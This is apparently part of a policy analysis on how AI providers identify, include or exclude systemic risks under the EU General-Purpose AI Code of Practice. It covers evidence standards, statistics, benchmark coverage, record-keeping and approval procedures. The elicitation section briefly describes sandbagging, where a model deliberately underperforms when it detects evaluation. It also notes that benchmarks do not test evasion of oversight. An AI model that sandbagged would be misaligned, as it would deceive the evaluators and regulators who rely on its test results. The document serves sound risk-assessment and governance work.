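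The frontier also moves. Hacker and colleagues warn of a "moving target", where a model's risks stop counting as systemic because newer models have overtaken it, even though people use it just as before. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes locating the frontier by combining scores from a varied set of existing benchmarks into a simpler measure of general capability, which can then be used to identify the models with high-impact capabilities. This would help a provider choose models for the comparison, but not determine whether a particular harm increases between them.

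### Three risks under each reading

The readings give different answers for the same risks:

| Risk | Narrow reading at its strictest | Increase test | Wide reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Excluded | Systemic | Systemic |
| Discrimination | Excluded | Depends on how people use the model | Systemic if widespread |
| Harm to public mental health | Excluded | Depends on what the added capabilities do | Systemic if widespread |

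Cyber offence is one of the four specified risks, so Signatories don't have to decide whether it is systemic, but it is useful for checking the readings. The Code treats it as systemic in every case, and Appendix 1.4 explains that the specified risks were chosen with the essential characteristics in mind. The strictest narrow reading would exclude cyber offence as a category, because weaker models can already write phishing emails and simple malicious code. That reading must therefore be wrong, at least as a reading of the Code. Cyber offence is specific to the frontier because more capable models can find vulnerabilities and carry out attacks that weaker ones cannot.

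The European Systemic Risk Board, the EU's financial-stability watchdog, also linked this risk to frontier AI models in a formal warning dated 25 June 2026, *Systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models*. The board defines systemic risk differently from the AI Act, as serious disruption of the financial system, so its warning does not settle how to read the Act. But the warning makes it harder to describe cyber risk as a problem that all models share equally.

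For discrimination, a provider may be able to show that its new model is no more biased than an older one. That is relevant but incomplete, because the new model can still harm more people if it is used more widely. Suppose both models wrongly reject 2% of qualified applicants from a minority group. If employers use the older model on 10,000 such applicants and the newer one on a million, wrongful rejections rise from 200 to 20,000.

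The argument then depends on why the model is used more widely. If employers adopt the newer model because it can run a whole selection process by itself, its capabilities explain the increase, and discrimination could pass the increase test. If they adopt it because it is cheaper or comes with software they already have, the argument rests on reach alone and works only under the wide reading. It can help to break the risk down, since stereotypes in casual conversation may be about as common in weak models as in strong ones, while biased decisions by autonomous agents may depend on abilities that only recent models have. If larger models show more prejudice, as in the dialect research that civil-society groups cited against the March draft, the rate of discrimination itself would be higher.

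The risk to public mental health is harder to judge. Some users might become emotionally dependent on a model, or it might reinforce their delusions. Holding a sympathetic conversation does not require frontier capabilities, so a provider could argue that a much weaker model would have the same effect. That argument is weaker if the newer model remembers months of conversation, speaks in a natural voice or is much more persuasive, because each of these could deepen users' attachment. On the wide reading, a very large number of users could be enough to make the harm systemic, because the definition includes public health.

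A provider can't assume that its work on harmful manipulation covers this risk, since a model might harm a lonely user without anyone intending it. Some of the harm may also be irreversible, which is a reason to keep the risk on the list if the comparison with weaker models is inconclusive.

### Turning each risk into scenarios

Once the provider has its list, it develops systemic risk scenarios under Measure 2.2 for every identified risk, including the four specified ones. The provider decides how many scenarios to develop and how detailed to make them, but the Code requires both the number and the level of detail to be "appropriate".

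A useful scenario describes who or what starts the chain of events, what the model contributes, how the harm spreads and whom it reaches. In a cyber offence scenario, a small criminal group might use the model to find a flaw in software that many hospitals use, then attack all of those hospitals in one night. In a discrimination scenario, a recruitment company might build the model into a product that thousands of employers use, so that the same bias affects applicants at all of them.

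A few detailed scenarios are easier to test than a long list of short ones, but they may leave out whole routes to harm. For CBRN risk, a provider that imagines only a novice working alone will learn little about what its model could do for a trained team. A sensible approach is to cover each clearly different route briefly and add detail where the harm would be most severe or the provider knows least. A short scenario can also help earlier, when the provider is unsure whether to select a candidate risk. If the provider cannot describe any plausible route from the model to large-scale harm, that is a reason to exclude the risk, though it may also mean that the provider needs better advice.

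The choice of scenarios affects much of the later work. Under Measure 3.3, the provider builds its model of the risk on them. Under Appendix 3.2, its testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the misusers in the scenario would be, so the tests may be too easy if a scenario features only amateurs. Appendix 2.2 allows lighter duties for a "similarly safe or safer" model only if, among other conditions, the provider foresees no scenario materially different from those for the reference model. This comparison is hard to make if the original scenarios were vague.

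## The evidence for including or excluding a risk

Whether a candidate risk meets the conditions in Appendix 1.2.1 depends on facts such as what the model can do, how many people use it and how it compares with weaker models. A provider usually needs less evidence to include a risk than to exclude one. One credible incident or worrying test result can be enough to include a risk. To exclude it, the provider has to support a negative claim, for example that its model cannot cause the harm or does not make it materially worse. Many sources that are good at revealing risks provide only weak evidence for such claims.

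### Sources other than the model itself

Measure 3.1 lists methods for gathering the general, "model-independent" information that providers use when compiling their list of candidate risks. Providers may vary the breadth and depth of the search to suit the risk.

| Method in Measure 3.1 | What it can show | Weakness as a reason to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Web searches | How people already misuse models | Careful offenders leave few public traces |
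| Literature reviews | How a harm works, and whether anyone has measured it | Many studies test models that are now out of date |
| Market analyses | What older and competing models can do | A harm that exists elsewhere may still be worse with this model |
| Training-data reviews | Whether the model learned from dangerous or tampered material | A model may combine harmless facts into something dangerous |
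| Incident data | That a harm has happened, and how | Victims may not report it or connect it with AI |
| Forecasts | Which capabilities or uses may arrive soon | Forecasts can be wrong, and their assumptions expire |
| Expert interviews and panels | Routes to harm that nobody has tested | Experts may share the same blind spot |
| Surveys and community consultations | Harms that people notice in daily life, including vulnerable people | People may not notice manipulation or dependence |

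Market analyses bear most directly on the increase test, because they can show which weaker models are available and what those models do. Old research is useful mainly as evidence for including a risk. A 2024 study in which models gave poor medical advice to vulnerable people is still a reason to consider that risk in 2026, but one in which models failed to help with a cyberattack is very weak evidence of what a provider's new model can do.

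Surveys and consultations may matter most for risks to fundamental rights and mental health, because there are few technical tests for some of these harms and the people affected may be the first to notice a problem.

A forecast can support including a risk before any harm is visible, but it can support excluding one only while its assumptions hold. Each provider should also check that its forecasts are consistent with each other. Measure 1.1 requires the provider to estimate in its Framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest systemic risk tier any of its models has reached. A provider that expects its models to become much more autonomous within a year can hardly exclude another risk on the assumption that their autonomy will stay the same.

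If the AI Office or the scientific panel has warned about a risk, a provider that excludes it should explain why the warning does not apply to its model, although the warning does not prove that the model poses the risk. If neither body has mentioned a risk, that is almost no evidence against it, since they may not have examined it.

### Incidents, near misses and usage data

A serious incident shows that a harm is possible and often how it happened. It rarely shows how common the harm is, because nobody knows how many similar cases went unreported. The Code's glossary defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Near misses are particularly useful as evidence for rare, severe risks, where waiting for harm would be unacceptable.

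A provider cannot infer much from finding no incidents if it has checked only its own reports. According to Recital (j) of the Code, information about a developing incident is often dispersed, and may be lost before the provider learns what happened. Measure 9.1 therefore has providers also look at police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases.

Usage data can show what people do with a model. This matters because, as Gardhouse and colleagues read the Code, providers identify risks partly from how capabilities are likely to appear in deployment. Measure 3.5 suggests several ways to collect such data, including user feedback, anonymous reporting channels and privacy-preserving analysis of logs. A provider normally has much more data on the use of its own chatbot than on the use of its customers' products, and almost none on what people do with a model they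 have downloaded. For a new model, it has only data from testers or from earlier models. Logs also usually don't show what happened after a conversation, such as what a user did after asking about self-harm.

Suppose a provider examines its logs and finds no harm. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) describe two ways to interpret this result. On a simple frequentist reading, an event that has not occurred in the data has a probability of zero. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior estimate of the probability, so it can give a figure above zero. They warn that the first reading rewards providers for collecting little data, since a provider that hardly looks for harm will find none. They call this kind of manoeuvre "risk hacking". Their paper is mainly about AI systems, but the Code uses the same definition of risk they analyse, from Article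 3(2) of the Act.

If a provider examines *n* randomly chosen users and finds no cases, a standard approximation puts the 95% upper limit on the true rate at about 3/*n*. For a sample of 10,000 users, that limit is 0.03%. If the provider has 50 million users, finding no cases in the sample is therefore compatible with up to 15,000 people being affected, even if the provider recognises every case in the sample.

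The result also depends on what the provider counts as an event. Gasiola and colleagues point out that the probability of harm may be tiny for one interaction but high for a year of use by a whole population. If one conversation in ten million leads to serious harm and people hold a billion conversations a year, the provider should expect about 100 cases. Recording only the probability per conversation would be misleading. Gasiola and colleagues recommend estimates under several interpretations, which here would mean giving both the probability per conversation and the expected number of cases per year.

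### Tests of the model

Evaluations are the most direct evidence of what a model can do. Measure 3.2's examples include question-and-answer sets, red-teaming, in which testers attack the model, and human uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without the model. A question-and-answer set may show that a model can state a fact about a pathogen, while an uplift study can show whether its answers help a person do something they could not do before. The measure also requires open-ended testing, which can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to include in a fixed test.

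Appendix 3 sets the standard for these evaluations, though strictly it applies only to those in Measure 3.2, which concern systemic risks the provider has already identified. A provider would be unwise to rely on this limit to exclude a candidate risk with a quick test that falls short of the standard. The glossary describes model evaluation as a technique for all stages of risk assessment, and a wrongly excluded risk may never undergo the more rigorous test that could expose the mistake. Measure 1.2 does allow "lighter-touch" evaluations that need not meet Appendix 3, but these are meant to monitor the model and show when it needs fuller assessment.

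Appendix 3.1 requires "high scientific and technical rigour", which the glossary reproduced by the Future of Life Institute divides into three components. One of these, internal validity, means that the result is accurate within the test. Ways to show it include adequate sample sizes, statistical power (the chance of detecting a real effect), and keeping test questions out of the training data. A discrimination test with 50 job applications would probably lack internal validity, because it could easily miss a difference that affects thousands of applicants.

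A test result has external validity if it is a reasonable guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. The provider can document how the test environment differs from the real one. A model that treats applicants fairly when it reads one short CV at a time may still rank them unfairly when it compares 200 long ones, so the test on single CVs would not support excluding the risk of discrimination in automated recruitment.

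Reproducibility means that others can obtain consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. It is especially important for an exclusion, because the provider may produce little other evidence about that risk. The glossary suggests independent reproduction or securely giving the AI Office enough test data, code and documentation.

A provider can also use tests of similar models. If a rival's model with comparable abilities manipulates people in a well-designed experiment, that is good reason to include the risk. A reassuring result is harder to apply to the provider's own model. The provider may not know how the rival ran the test, and the glossary defines a "similar model" only as one that the provider assumes is materially similar, based on the information it has.

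Independent testers could make a close decision more credible. Appendix 3.5 generally requires external evaluations only for the systemic risks a provider identifies, but the provider can also commission them for candidates it leaves out. The AI Office has begun to develop a system for scoring external evaluators on their qualifications and independence, which it presented to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. The European Commission's web page for the workshop report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, lists criteria that include domain expertise and freedom from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. The views in the report may still change, but providers can already check evaluators against these criteria.

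### Why an under-elicited test cannot support an exclusion

Elicitation is the technical work of finding out what a model can do. Testers may improve the prompts, give the model tools and more computing time, or fine-tune it for the task. The UK government's AI Security Institute explains in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* that good elicitation helps evaluators avoid underestimating a model's capabilities.

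If a model completes a dangerous task during testing, it can do that task under those conditions. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have used a bad prompt, withheld a necessary tool or stopped too soon. Until the provider has ruled out these other explanations, the failure cannot support a claim that the model is incapable.

The number of attempts alone can change whether a model appears able to do a task. Suppose a model solves a task in 20% of independent attempts. A tester who tries once will usually see it fail, but the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. An attacker who can check the answers needs only one success. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the reported practices of eight developers with Appendix 3.2. Its entries include five-attempt results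 in CBRN tests and flexible limits on text length in cyber tests.

Appendix 3.2 requires at least state-of-the-art techniques that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model during the test. Deception includes sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability, for instance because it detects that it is being evaluated. Refusals can also hide a model's ability, since a model may decline to explain an attack that it could explain. Appendix 3.4 therefore calls for access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and requires enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that artificially lower the scores. It also gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for testing most risks with most methods, so an exclusion based on much shorter testing is hard to defend.

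For many risks outside the four specified ones, elicitation depends mainly on testing under realistic conditions. Emotional dependence, for example, might develop over weeks of conversation with a model that retains information about its user. Testing the model with single questions and its memory turned off would miss this, however many questions testers asked and however skilfully they worded them.

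The glossary limits elicitation to what someone "can likely" attain. A provider therefore doesn't have to assume unlimited money and expertise, but it has to assume at least as much as the relevant misusers would have. This limit partly answers an objection providers might raise, that testers can make almost any model look dangerous if they try hard enough.

### What public benchmarks cover

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions or tasks. Providers often publish benchmark scores, so they might be tempted to use them as evidence about risk. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined how well such benchmarks match the capabilities and propensities in the Code.

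The researchers reviewed public documents from five major developers and assembled six benchmarks with 194,955 questions. Five of the benchmarks were in common use, including MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and BBQ, which tests for social bias. They added the newer Humanity's Last Exam to see whether expert-written questions would do better. Human experts labelled a sample of 597 questions, which the researchers used to choose an AI model to classify the full set. The model's agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

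On average across the benchmarks, 61.6% of the relevant questions tested a model's tendency to state falsehoods as fact, 31.2% tested reliability and 17.2% tested discriminatory bias. (The shares total more than 100% because one question can count under several headings.) No question tested whether a model can evade human oversight, replicate or improve itself, or automate AI research. None tested collusion or conflict between AI systems.

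Prandi and colleagues then grouped these results under the four specified risks, using their own judgement about which capabilities and propensities contribute to each:

| Specified risk | Reported coverage | Questions behind the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 88.2% | Mostly falsehoods and bias; 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| CBRN | 1.7% | 17 on CBRN capabilities |
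| Cyber offence | 0.8% | 31 on offensive cyber capabilities |
| Loss of control | 0.4% | 813 of 844 on misalignment, mostly knowledge of ethical theories |

The 88.2% is much less reassuring than it seems. Only about 0.3% of all questions directly concern manipulation, persuasion or deception, and the total counts some questions more than once. A model could score well on almost everything in that row and still be very good at manipulating people.

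The low figures also need some caution. The researchers left out coding benchmarks and SecureBio, a biology-related benchmark that their own review found in use at OpenAI and Anthropic. The counts for cyber and CBRN would probably have been higher with them. Rare categories are also hard to validate with a sample of 597 questions. At the rates the judge reported, a sample that size would probably contain no CBRN questions, so the good overall agreement is little evidence of the judge's accuracy there. Some totals differ slightly between the paper's tables. General benchmarks are still inadequate evidence for excluding a risk, but the low figures don't show that these dangers go untested, since the researchers note that companies use more specialised and often confidential evaluations.

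For risks outside the fixed list, the study's 13 capabilities leave a different gap, since they omit the final Code's 14th, which concerns infringement of fundamental rights. Discrimination appears only as a propensity, and BBQ supplies 96.4% of the questions on it. BBQ covers nine protected characteristics from a mostly Western perspective, and Prandi and colleagues point out that it leaves gaps where characteristics such as race and gender interact. A good BBQ score is therefore relevant to discrimination but far from enough to exclude it as a risk.

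*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes a more targeted collection of 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, grouped under the four specified risks. The team linked each benchmark to particular harms using the MIT Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks, and then linked those harms to the Code's categories. It also removed near-duplicate questions and limited how much any one benchmark could contribute. The collection is a better starting point than general exam questions because the team chose benchmarks that it judged to give the clearest evidence for each risk. But it covers only the four specified risks, so it is of little help in deciding whether to include others.

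### How strong the evidence must be

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets no confidence level, minimum sample or probability below which a provider may exclude a risk. Its best guidance is in recitals (a), (c) and (g).

Under recital (a), appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk. A provider can therefore use a simple method when it clearly rules out the risk, for example when the model cannot produce a type of output that the harm requires. If a simple method leaves real doubt, the provider should use a more advanced one before excluding the risk.

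Recital (c) makes the scrutiny and the detail of documentation proportionate to the risk. A provider can deal with a remote and minor harm in a few sentences, but it first needs some idea of how serious the harm is. Gasiola and colleagues describe a "severity-first" approach that would help, which means assessing severity first, then spending resources on estimating probability where the severity is high enough. They propose it as a reading of how the Act classifies AI systems, but it suits the Code as well, since probability is often harder to estimate than severity. Where a harm has no natural unit, as with freedom of expression, they suggest ranking it on a coarse scale instead of giving it a monetary value.

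Expected risk, a common way to combine probability and severity, is the sum of each possible harm's probability multiplied by its severity. On that measure, a 1 in 10,000 chance of 100,000 deaths equals ten certain deaths. A provider that relies only on this measure could exclude a catastrophe because it is unlikely. For severe harms, it is safer to check whether the exclusion still holds at the upper end of the range of plausible estimates. A central estimate may be enough for modest and reversible harms.

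The precautionary principle in recital (g) applies particularly where the available data do not yet allow a complete assessment, so a lack of good studies is a poor reason to exclude a serious risk. Industry's concern about limited resources is a fair reason to limit how broadly the principle is applied, since a provider can imagine an almost unlimited number of unstudied harms. The recital concerns gaps in the data about systemic risks, so providers still need some reason to think that a harm could be systemic. A plausible route to large-scale harm would be a sensible minimum.

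Measure 4.1 applies only after a risk has been identified, when the provider decides whether that risk is acceptable. The safety margin used in that decision has to take into account under-elicitation and the historical accuracy of similar assessments. When deciding whether to exclude a risk, a provider could similarly check how often later evidence has contradicted its earlier exclusions. If it has repeatedly had to put risks back on the list, it should require stronger evidence before excluding another.

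### An invented example

Suppose a model produces only text and has 40 million users in the EU. Its provider is deciding whether to exclude two candidate risks, non-consensual intimate images and harm to public mental health.

The case for excluding the first is strong. The model cannot output an image, and the provider can confirm this from the model's design without estimating any probability. It still has to consider indirect help with separate image tools. A careful provider might record:

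> *Non-consensual intimate images are not a systemic risk from this model.* No version of the model can create or edit images. The company checked its own products and asked its main customers, and found no product that connects the model to an image generator. The model could explain how to use a separate tool, but the tools the company examined need little more than an uploaded photograph, and a much weaker model gave equally useful instructions. The company therefore sees no material increase in risk from this model's capabilities. This reasoning would no longer hold if the model became able to produce images or a customer connected it to an image generator.

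For mental health, the provider has random samples of 20,000 users of a new model and 20,000 users of an older, weaker one. Reviewers find signs of emotional dependence in 40 users of the new model and 30 users of the older one. The rate for the new model is 0.20% (95% confidence interval about 0.15% to 0.27%). Among 40 million users, that rate would mean about 80,000 people with these signs, with a range of roughly 59,000 to 109,000. The provider might want to argue that the older model has much the same problem, so the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities.

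The data are too imprecise to show whether the newer model makes dependence worse. The difference between the models is 0.05 percentage points, with an interval of about −0.03 to 0.13. The provider might report "no significant difference" because the interval includes zero, but the interval is compatible with anything from about 13,000 fewer people showing signs of dependence to about 53,000 more.

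The study was also likely to miss a difference of this size. If the true rates were 0.20% and 0.15%, samples of 20,000 would detect the difference only about 22% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would require roughly 110,000 users of each model. To argue that the models are equivalent, the provider should decide in advance what difference would be too small to matter, then show that the whole interval lies within that limit. If the limit were 0.02 percentage points, or 8,000 people, the present interval would extend well beyond it.

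The intervals cover only sampling uncertainty. If reviewers wrongly flag one unaffected user in a thousand, about 20 of the 40 cases are false alarms. If they miss quiet or gradual dependence, the true number could be higher. People who are already lonely may choose the newer model more often, so a higher rate would not prove the model caused the problem. A comparison of similar users, or a trial that randomly assigns features such as long-term memory, would give better evidence about cause.

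The provider has no proof that the newer model is worse, but it doesn't need proof to keep the risk on the list. The possible harm is serious, it could affect tens of thousands of people, and the evidence for excluding it is inconclusive. A careful provider might record:

> *The company treats harm to public mental health as a systemic risk.* Reviewers found signs of dependence in 40 of 20,000 users of this model and 30 of 20,000 users of an older one. The difference is 0.05 percentage points (95% interval −0.03 to 0.13), so the company cannot rule out a material increase. The reviewers' error rate is unknown, and the two groups of users may differ. Some customers use the model in companionship products, so the harm could spread beyond the company's own service. The company will assess the risk in full and compare larger groups of similar users. It would reconsider this decision if that comparison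 proved fair and showed that any increase was below a limit set in advance.

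## What must be written down, and who sees it

Records like the two in the invented example start as internal files. Whether anyone outside the company reads them depends on which of four documents the provider puts them in. The table follows the chapter's English text as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. "Release" means placing the model on the market.

| Document | What it covers about the choice of risks | First deadline | Reader | Permitted redactions | Retention |
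|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework (Measures 1.1 and 1.4) | The general method for identifying risks, and acceptance criteria for the identified ones | Provider confirms it within four weeks of the Article 52(1) notification and at least two weeks before release, then gives access within five business days | AI Office | None | No period of its own |
| Model Report (Measures 7.1–7.5 and 7.7) | How the provider identified this model's risks, which it found, and a justification | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | AI Office | Only those that national security laws require | No period of its own |
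| Records for the AI Office (Measure 10.1) | Key decisions in the risk assessment | No fixed date; the provider must be able to supply them on request | AI Office, if it asks | None mentioned | At least 10 years after release for technical records; unclear for key decisions |
| Public summary (Measure 10.2) | High-level results of the risk assessment | No fixed date; required only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks | Anyone | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information | No period stated |

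The Framework covers all of a provider's models, so it mainly describes the method for choosing risks. Measure 1.1 requires a "high-level description" of the processes for systemic risk assessment, which under the glossary includes identifying risks. The Framework also contains acceptance criteria for the risks the provider identified. The AI Office can infer from these criteria which risks the provider included, but not which it rejected.

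The results for a particular model belong in the Model Report. A provider should compare its exclusions with other parts of that report, because an exclusion may depend on facts stated there. Measure 7.1 requires the provider to describe how it expects people to use the model, and Measure 7.3(1)(b) requires it to explain its assumptions and uncertainties about that use. Under Measure 7.3(4), it also describes its development plans for the next six months and how future versions may differ. If the provider planned to add image generation, for instance, the exclusion of intimate images in the earlier example would soon be out of date.

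A provider cannot withhold anything from the AI Office's copies on grounds of commercial secrecy. Recital (d) of the Code instead refers to Article 78 of the Act, which governs how the authorities protect confidential information. The exception for national security laws appears in Measure 7.7 but not in Measure 1.4, so a provider subject to such laws should keep classified details out of its Framework.

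The public may learn very little. Even when Measure 10.2 requires a summary of the Model Report, the summary needs only high-level descriptions of the assessment results and mitigations. The measure does not mention rejected risks, and it requires no such summary for a "similarly safe or safer" model.

### How long to keep the reasons

Measure 10.1 begins with technical records of the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, its evaluations and its safety mitigations. In the Code's Transparency chapter, the European Commission (2025) explains that Measure 10.1 covers the documentation duties in Annex XI, Section 2 of the Act. Those duties apply only to models with systemic risk.

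The sentence about keeping documentation for ten years comes directly after this list and before the requirement that Signatories keep track of their "processes, measures, and key decisions". If the ten-year period applies only to the list before it, it covers the technical records but not the reasons for excluding a risk. However, the whole measure is titled "Documentation", so the period may apply to everything in it.

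It is safer to keep the reasons for ten years too. A provider that deleted them after two years might still have its test results but be unable to show what it had concluded from them. Measure 9.4 requires Signatories to keep incident data for only five years, so if an exclusion relies on such data, the provider should keep a copy with the decision for the full ten.

### Late reports and smaller firms

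If a provider confirms its Framework on the last permitted day, the AI Office receives access about a week before release. The Model Report, which shows how the provider applied the Framework's general method to the model, may not arrive until the day of release, so the AI Office could have no time to study it beforehand.

Measure 7.7 allows the provider to deliver the Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith and the provider submits an interim report without delay. The interim report must explain why the provider considers the risks acceptable, when that justification would no longer hold, how it decided to proceed, and whether the model materially changes the wider risk landscape (Measures 7.2 and 7.5).

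The interim report does not have to include anything from Measure 7.3, where the provider describes how it identified the risks. People may therefore use a model for three weeks while the AI Office knows which risks the provider accepted but not how it chose them. Measure 1.2 requires a full risk assessment before release, so the provider already has this information, and the delay only gives it more time to write the report. Adding a one-page list of candidate risks to the interim report should take little extra work.

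Small and medium-sized enterprises and small mid-cap companies may reduce the level of detail in their Model Reports "to the extent necessary to reflect size and capacity constraints". This does not release them from identifying risks under Measure 2.1 or keeping records under Measure 10.1. A start-up might reasonably explain a simple exclusion in one sentence where a large company would write a page, but it still needs a reason. Under Recital (h), smaller firms may also be exempt from some reporting commitments, though they can still follow them voluntarily.

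### Must the Model Report explain exclusions?

Suppose a Model Report covers the four specified risks and harm to public mental health but does not mention discrimination. The AI Office cannot tell whether the provider examined discrimination and rejected it as a systemic risk, or never considered it.

Measure 7.3(1)(a) requires a description of how the provider identified risks under the five types in Appendix 1.1. Point (d) requires a description of the model's systemic risks "and a justification therefor". Measure 7.3(1) does not expressly require the provider to explain why it rejected a candidate risk, and a provider could arguably satisfy both points without naming any candidate it rejected.

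The Code can be read as letting providers keep their reasons for exclusions in internal files until the AI Office requests them, or as requiring those reasons in the Model Report. The European Commission's report *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets a different part of the Code, Commitment 8, by its wording, context and purpose, and also considers proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a legal provision should have practical effect. The same methods are useful for choosing between the two readings.

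The Code's wording and context both support the case for internal files. The "results" of risk identification are most naturally the risks the provider identified, which do not include rejected candidates. Measure 7.4 requires a justification if no independent external evaluator took part in the model evaluations, and Measure 7.3(3) requires one if the provider departs from a listed security measure. The drafters therefore knew how to require reasons for something a provider had not done, but they wrote no such rule for rejected risks, in the final text or in the December and March drafts. Measure 10.1 also provides a place to record key decisions and lets the AI Office request those records, which would be less necessary if every key decision had to appear in the Model Report.

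A thorough provider may start with a hundred candidate risks. If it had to defend every rejection to its regulator, it would have an incentive to list fewer, which would make its search for risks worse. Given the proportionality principle in recital (c), the Code cannot require a long defence of each trivial exclusion.

The argument for including rejected risks in the Model Report rests on the opening words of Measure 7.3(1), which cover the results and "any information relevant to understanding them". The list that follows begins with "including", which the glossary defines as introducing a minimum, so the report may have to cover exclusions even though the list does not mention them. It is hard to understand why a provider found five systemic risks without knowing which others it considered. Recital (i) also calls for the Code to be interpreted in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating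 systemic risks, and a report that left out a wrongly rejected risk would defeat that aim.

Some of the other arguments for this reading are weaker. One is that the "justification" in point (d) covers the choice of risks, since justifying a list could mean showing that it is complete. However, the two items that point (d) expressly includes, risk estimates and a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards, concern the size of each risk rather than the completeness of the list.

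The argument from practical effect is also inconclusive. The AI Office cannot easily ask for the record of an exclusion it does not know about, but it could ask for the records of all key decisions at once. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

On balance, the Code allows a provider to keep its full analysis of each rejected risk in internal files. It gives much less support for omitting the rejected candidates from the Model Report entirely, because their names and the main reasons for rejecting them are plainly relevant to understanding the results. A sensible Model Report would list every candidate with the decision and a sentence or two of explanation. It would give more detail on severe risks and close decisions, and could group trivial candidates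 together. This would take little work, since the provider has already analysed them all.

A provider that follows the narrower reading takes a limited but real risk. The legal duty to assess systemic risks comes from Article 55 of the Act, so leaving an explanation out of the Model Report would probably not be a separate breach of the Act. But the omission would make the report less useful as evidence that the provider had met that duty.

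### What the internal file must contain

Even on the narrower reading, the provider needs a record. The Code does not define "key decisions", but excluding a serious candidate should count as one, because the risk is then left out of the later stages of assessment.

Measure 10.1 allows providers to keep this information in several places and compile it when the AI Office asks. Meeting minutes might contain the decision, for example, while a research team holds the data. But Signatories must "keep track of" key decisions, so they cannot wait for a request before writing down their reasons. An explanation written two years later would also be less convincing, because the provider would know which facts turned out to matter.

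Measure 7.3(1)(e) covers evaluations relevant to the systemic risks stemming from the model, so a provider might leave out a test that led it to reject a candidate risk. Measure 10.1 is broader and requires a detailed description of all evaluations "conducted pursuant to this Chapter", which should include a test that helped the provider apply Measure 2.1. The provider should therefore keep the test record for ten years, even if the test never appears in the Model Report.

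### Who approves the decision

A Framework or Model Report counts as "confirmed" once it has the approvals that the company's own governance procedures require. The Code does not name a person who must approve the choice of risks, but Commitment 8 limits how a company can design its governance procedures.

The October 2026 report by the European Commission focuses on Measure 8.1, the part of Commitment 8 it considers most in need of clarification, and includes a detailed checklist for it. Providers have to define four responsibilities and describe in their Framework who holds them:

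- **Ownership** means managing the risks. It would usually belong to executives who also run the business activities that create them, such as the head of research or product.
- **Support and monitoring** includes carrying out risk assessments. It would usually belong to an executive such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run those business activities.
- **Oversight** belongs to a committee of the board or another suitable independent body.
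- **Assurance** means checking that the whole arrangement is adequate, usually through internal audit and, where appropriate, outside auditors.

The examples come from a model arrangement in Measure 8.1. A provider that follows this arrangement, as appropriate for its risks, can presume that it has fulfilled the measure. The arrangement resembles the "three lines of defence", in which managers are responsible for the risks of their work, risk specialists support and challenge them, and internal auditors check both. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) suggested that AI companies could use this model to decide who is responsible for AI risk. He described it as best practice in industries such as finance and aviation.

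It is safer to require two approvals to exclude a risk, one from the executive who owns the risk and one from the chief risk officer, than to leave the decision to the head of research or product. That person knows the model and will have to deal with the consequences, but an exclusion also saves their teams work and may prevent a delay to the release. The board committee could decide cases where the two approvers disagree or where the possible harm is very severe. Internal auditors should check a sample of excluded risks as well as accepted ones, since mistaken exclusions are less likely to be discovered later.

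The law firm Latham & Watkins warns that the Code's compliance and audit structures may conflict with the way companies already divide responsibility. This is a fair concern for a company without a separate risk executive. But Measure 8.1 is somewhat flexible, because it calls for an allocation of responsibility that suits the company's structure and complexity, and the model arrangement is only one way to comply. Smaller firms have simpler options, such as giving oversight mainly to a single member of the supervisory body.

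An approver also needs enough information to disagree. Under Measure 8.2, the resources a company must provide include access to information and knowledge, so a one-line recommendation shortly before release would be a poor basis for approval. Measure 8.3 lists being able to challenge decisions about systemic risk as one sign of a healthy risk culture. The Code does not require a written record of disagreement, but such a record is good evidence that people could object and that someone considered their objections.

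### METR's example as a drafting model

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) describes how a hypothetical developer would manage systemic risks under the Code. It replaces an earlier sample that METR based on the March draft of the Code. METR released the text into the public domain, so any provider may copy it.

Its most useful sentence for this purpose is a promise to describe "the specific risks considered and reasons for including or excluding them" in model cards, which are documents that developers usually publish with a model. This fills the gap in Measure 7.3(1), and it would let the public see the reasons as well. A provider that copies the sentence should be sure it can keep the promise, because it must periodically assess whether it is following its own Framework. A more cautious version might read:

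> *For each model, the company lists in its Model Report every candidate risk it considered, its decision and the main reason. It keeps the full record of each decision for at least ten years after release. It publishes a shorter version, without details that would weaken its safeguards.*

METR revised its criteria for selecting additional risks between the August and November 2025 versions. The August version refers to risks with potential for "significant societal impact at scale". The November version lists significant impact and spread across the value chain as separate criteria. Together with a criterion about advanced capabilities, these match the three essential characteristics in Appendix 1.2.1 much more closely. Neither version states that a risk must have all three, so a provider that reads the appendix that way should add this requirement.

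The November version also drops the August text's useful examples of risks to review in that passage. Those examples included risks to freedom of expression and from concentration of power, but omitted others in Appendix 1.1, such as risks to public mental health and non-discrimination. A provider would do better to copy the full list from Appendix 1.1 into its Framework.

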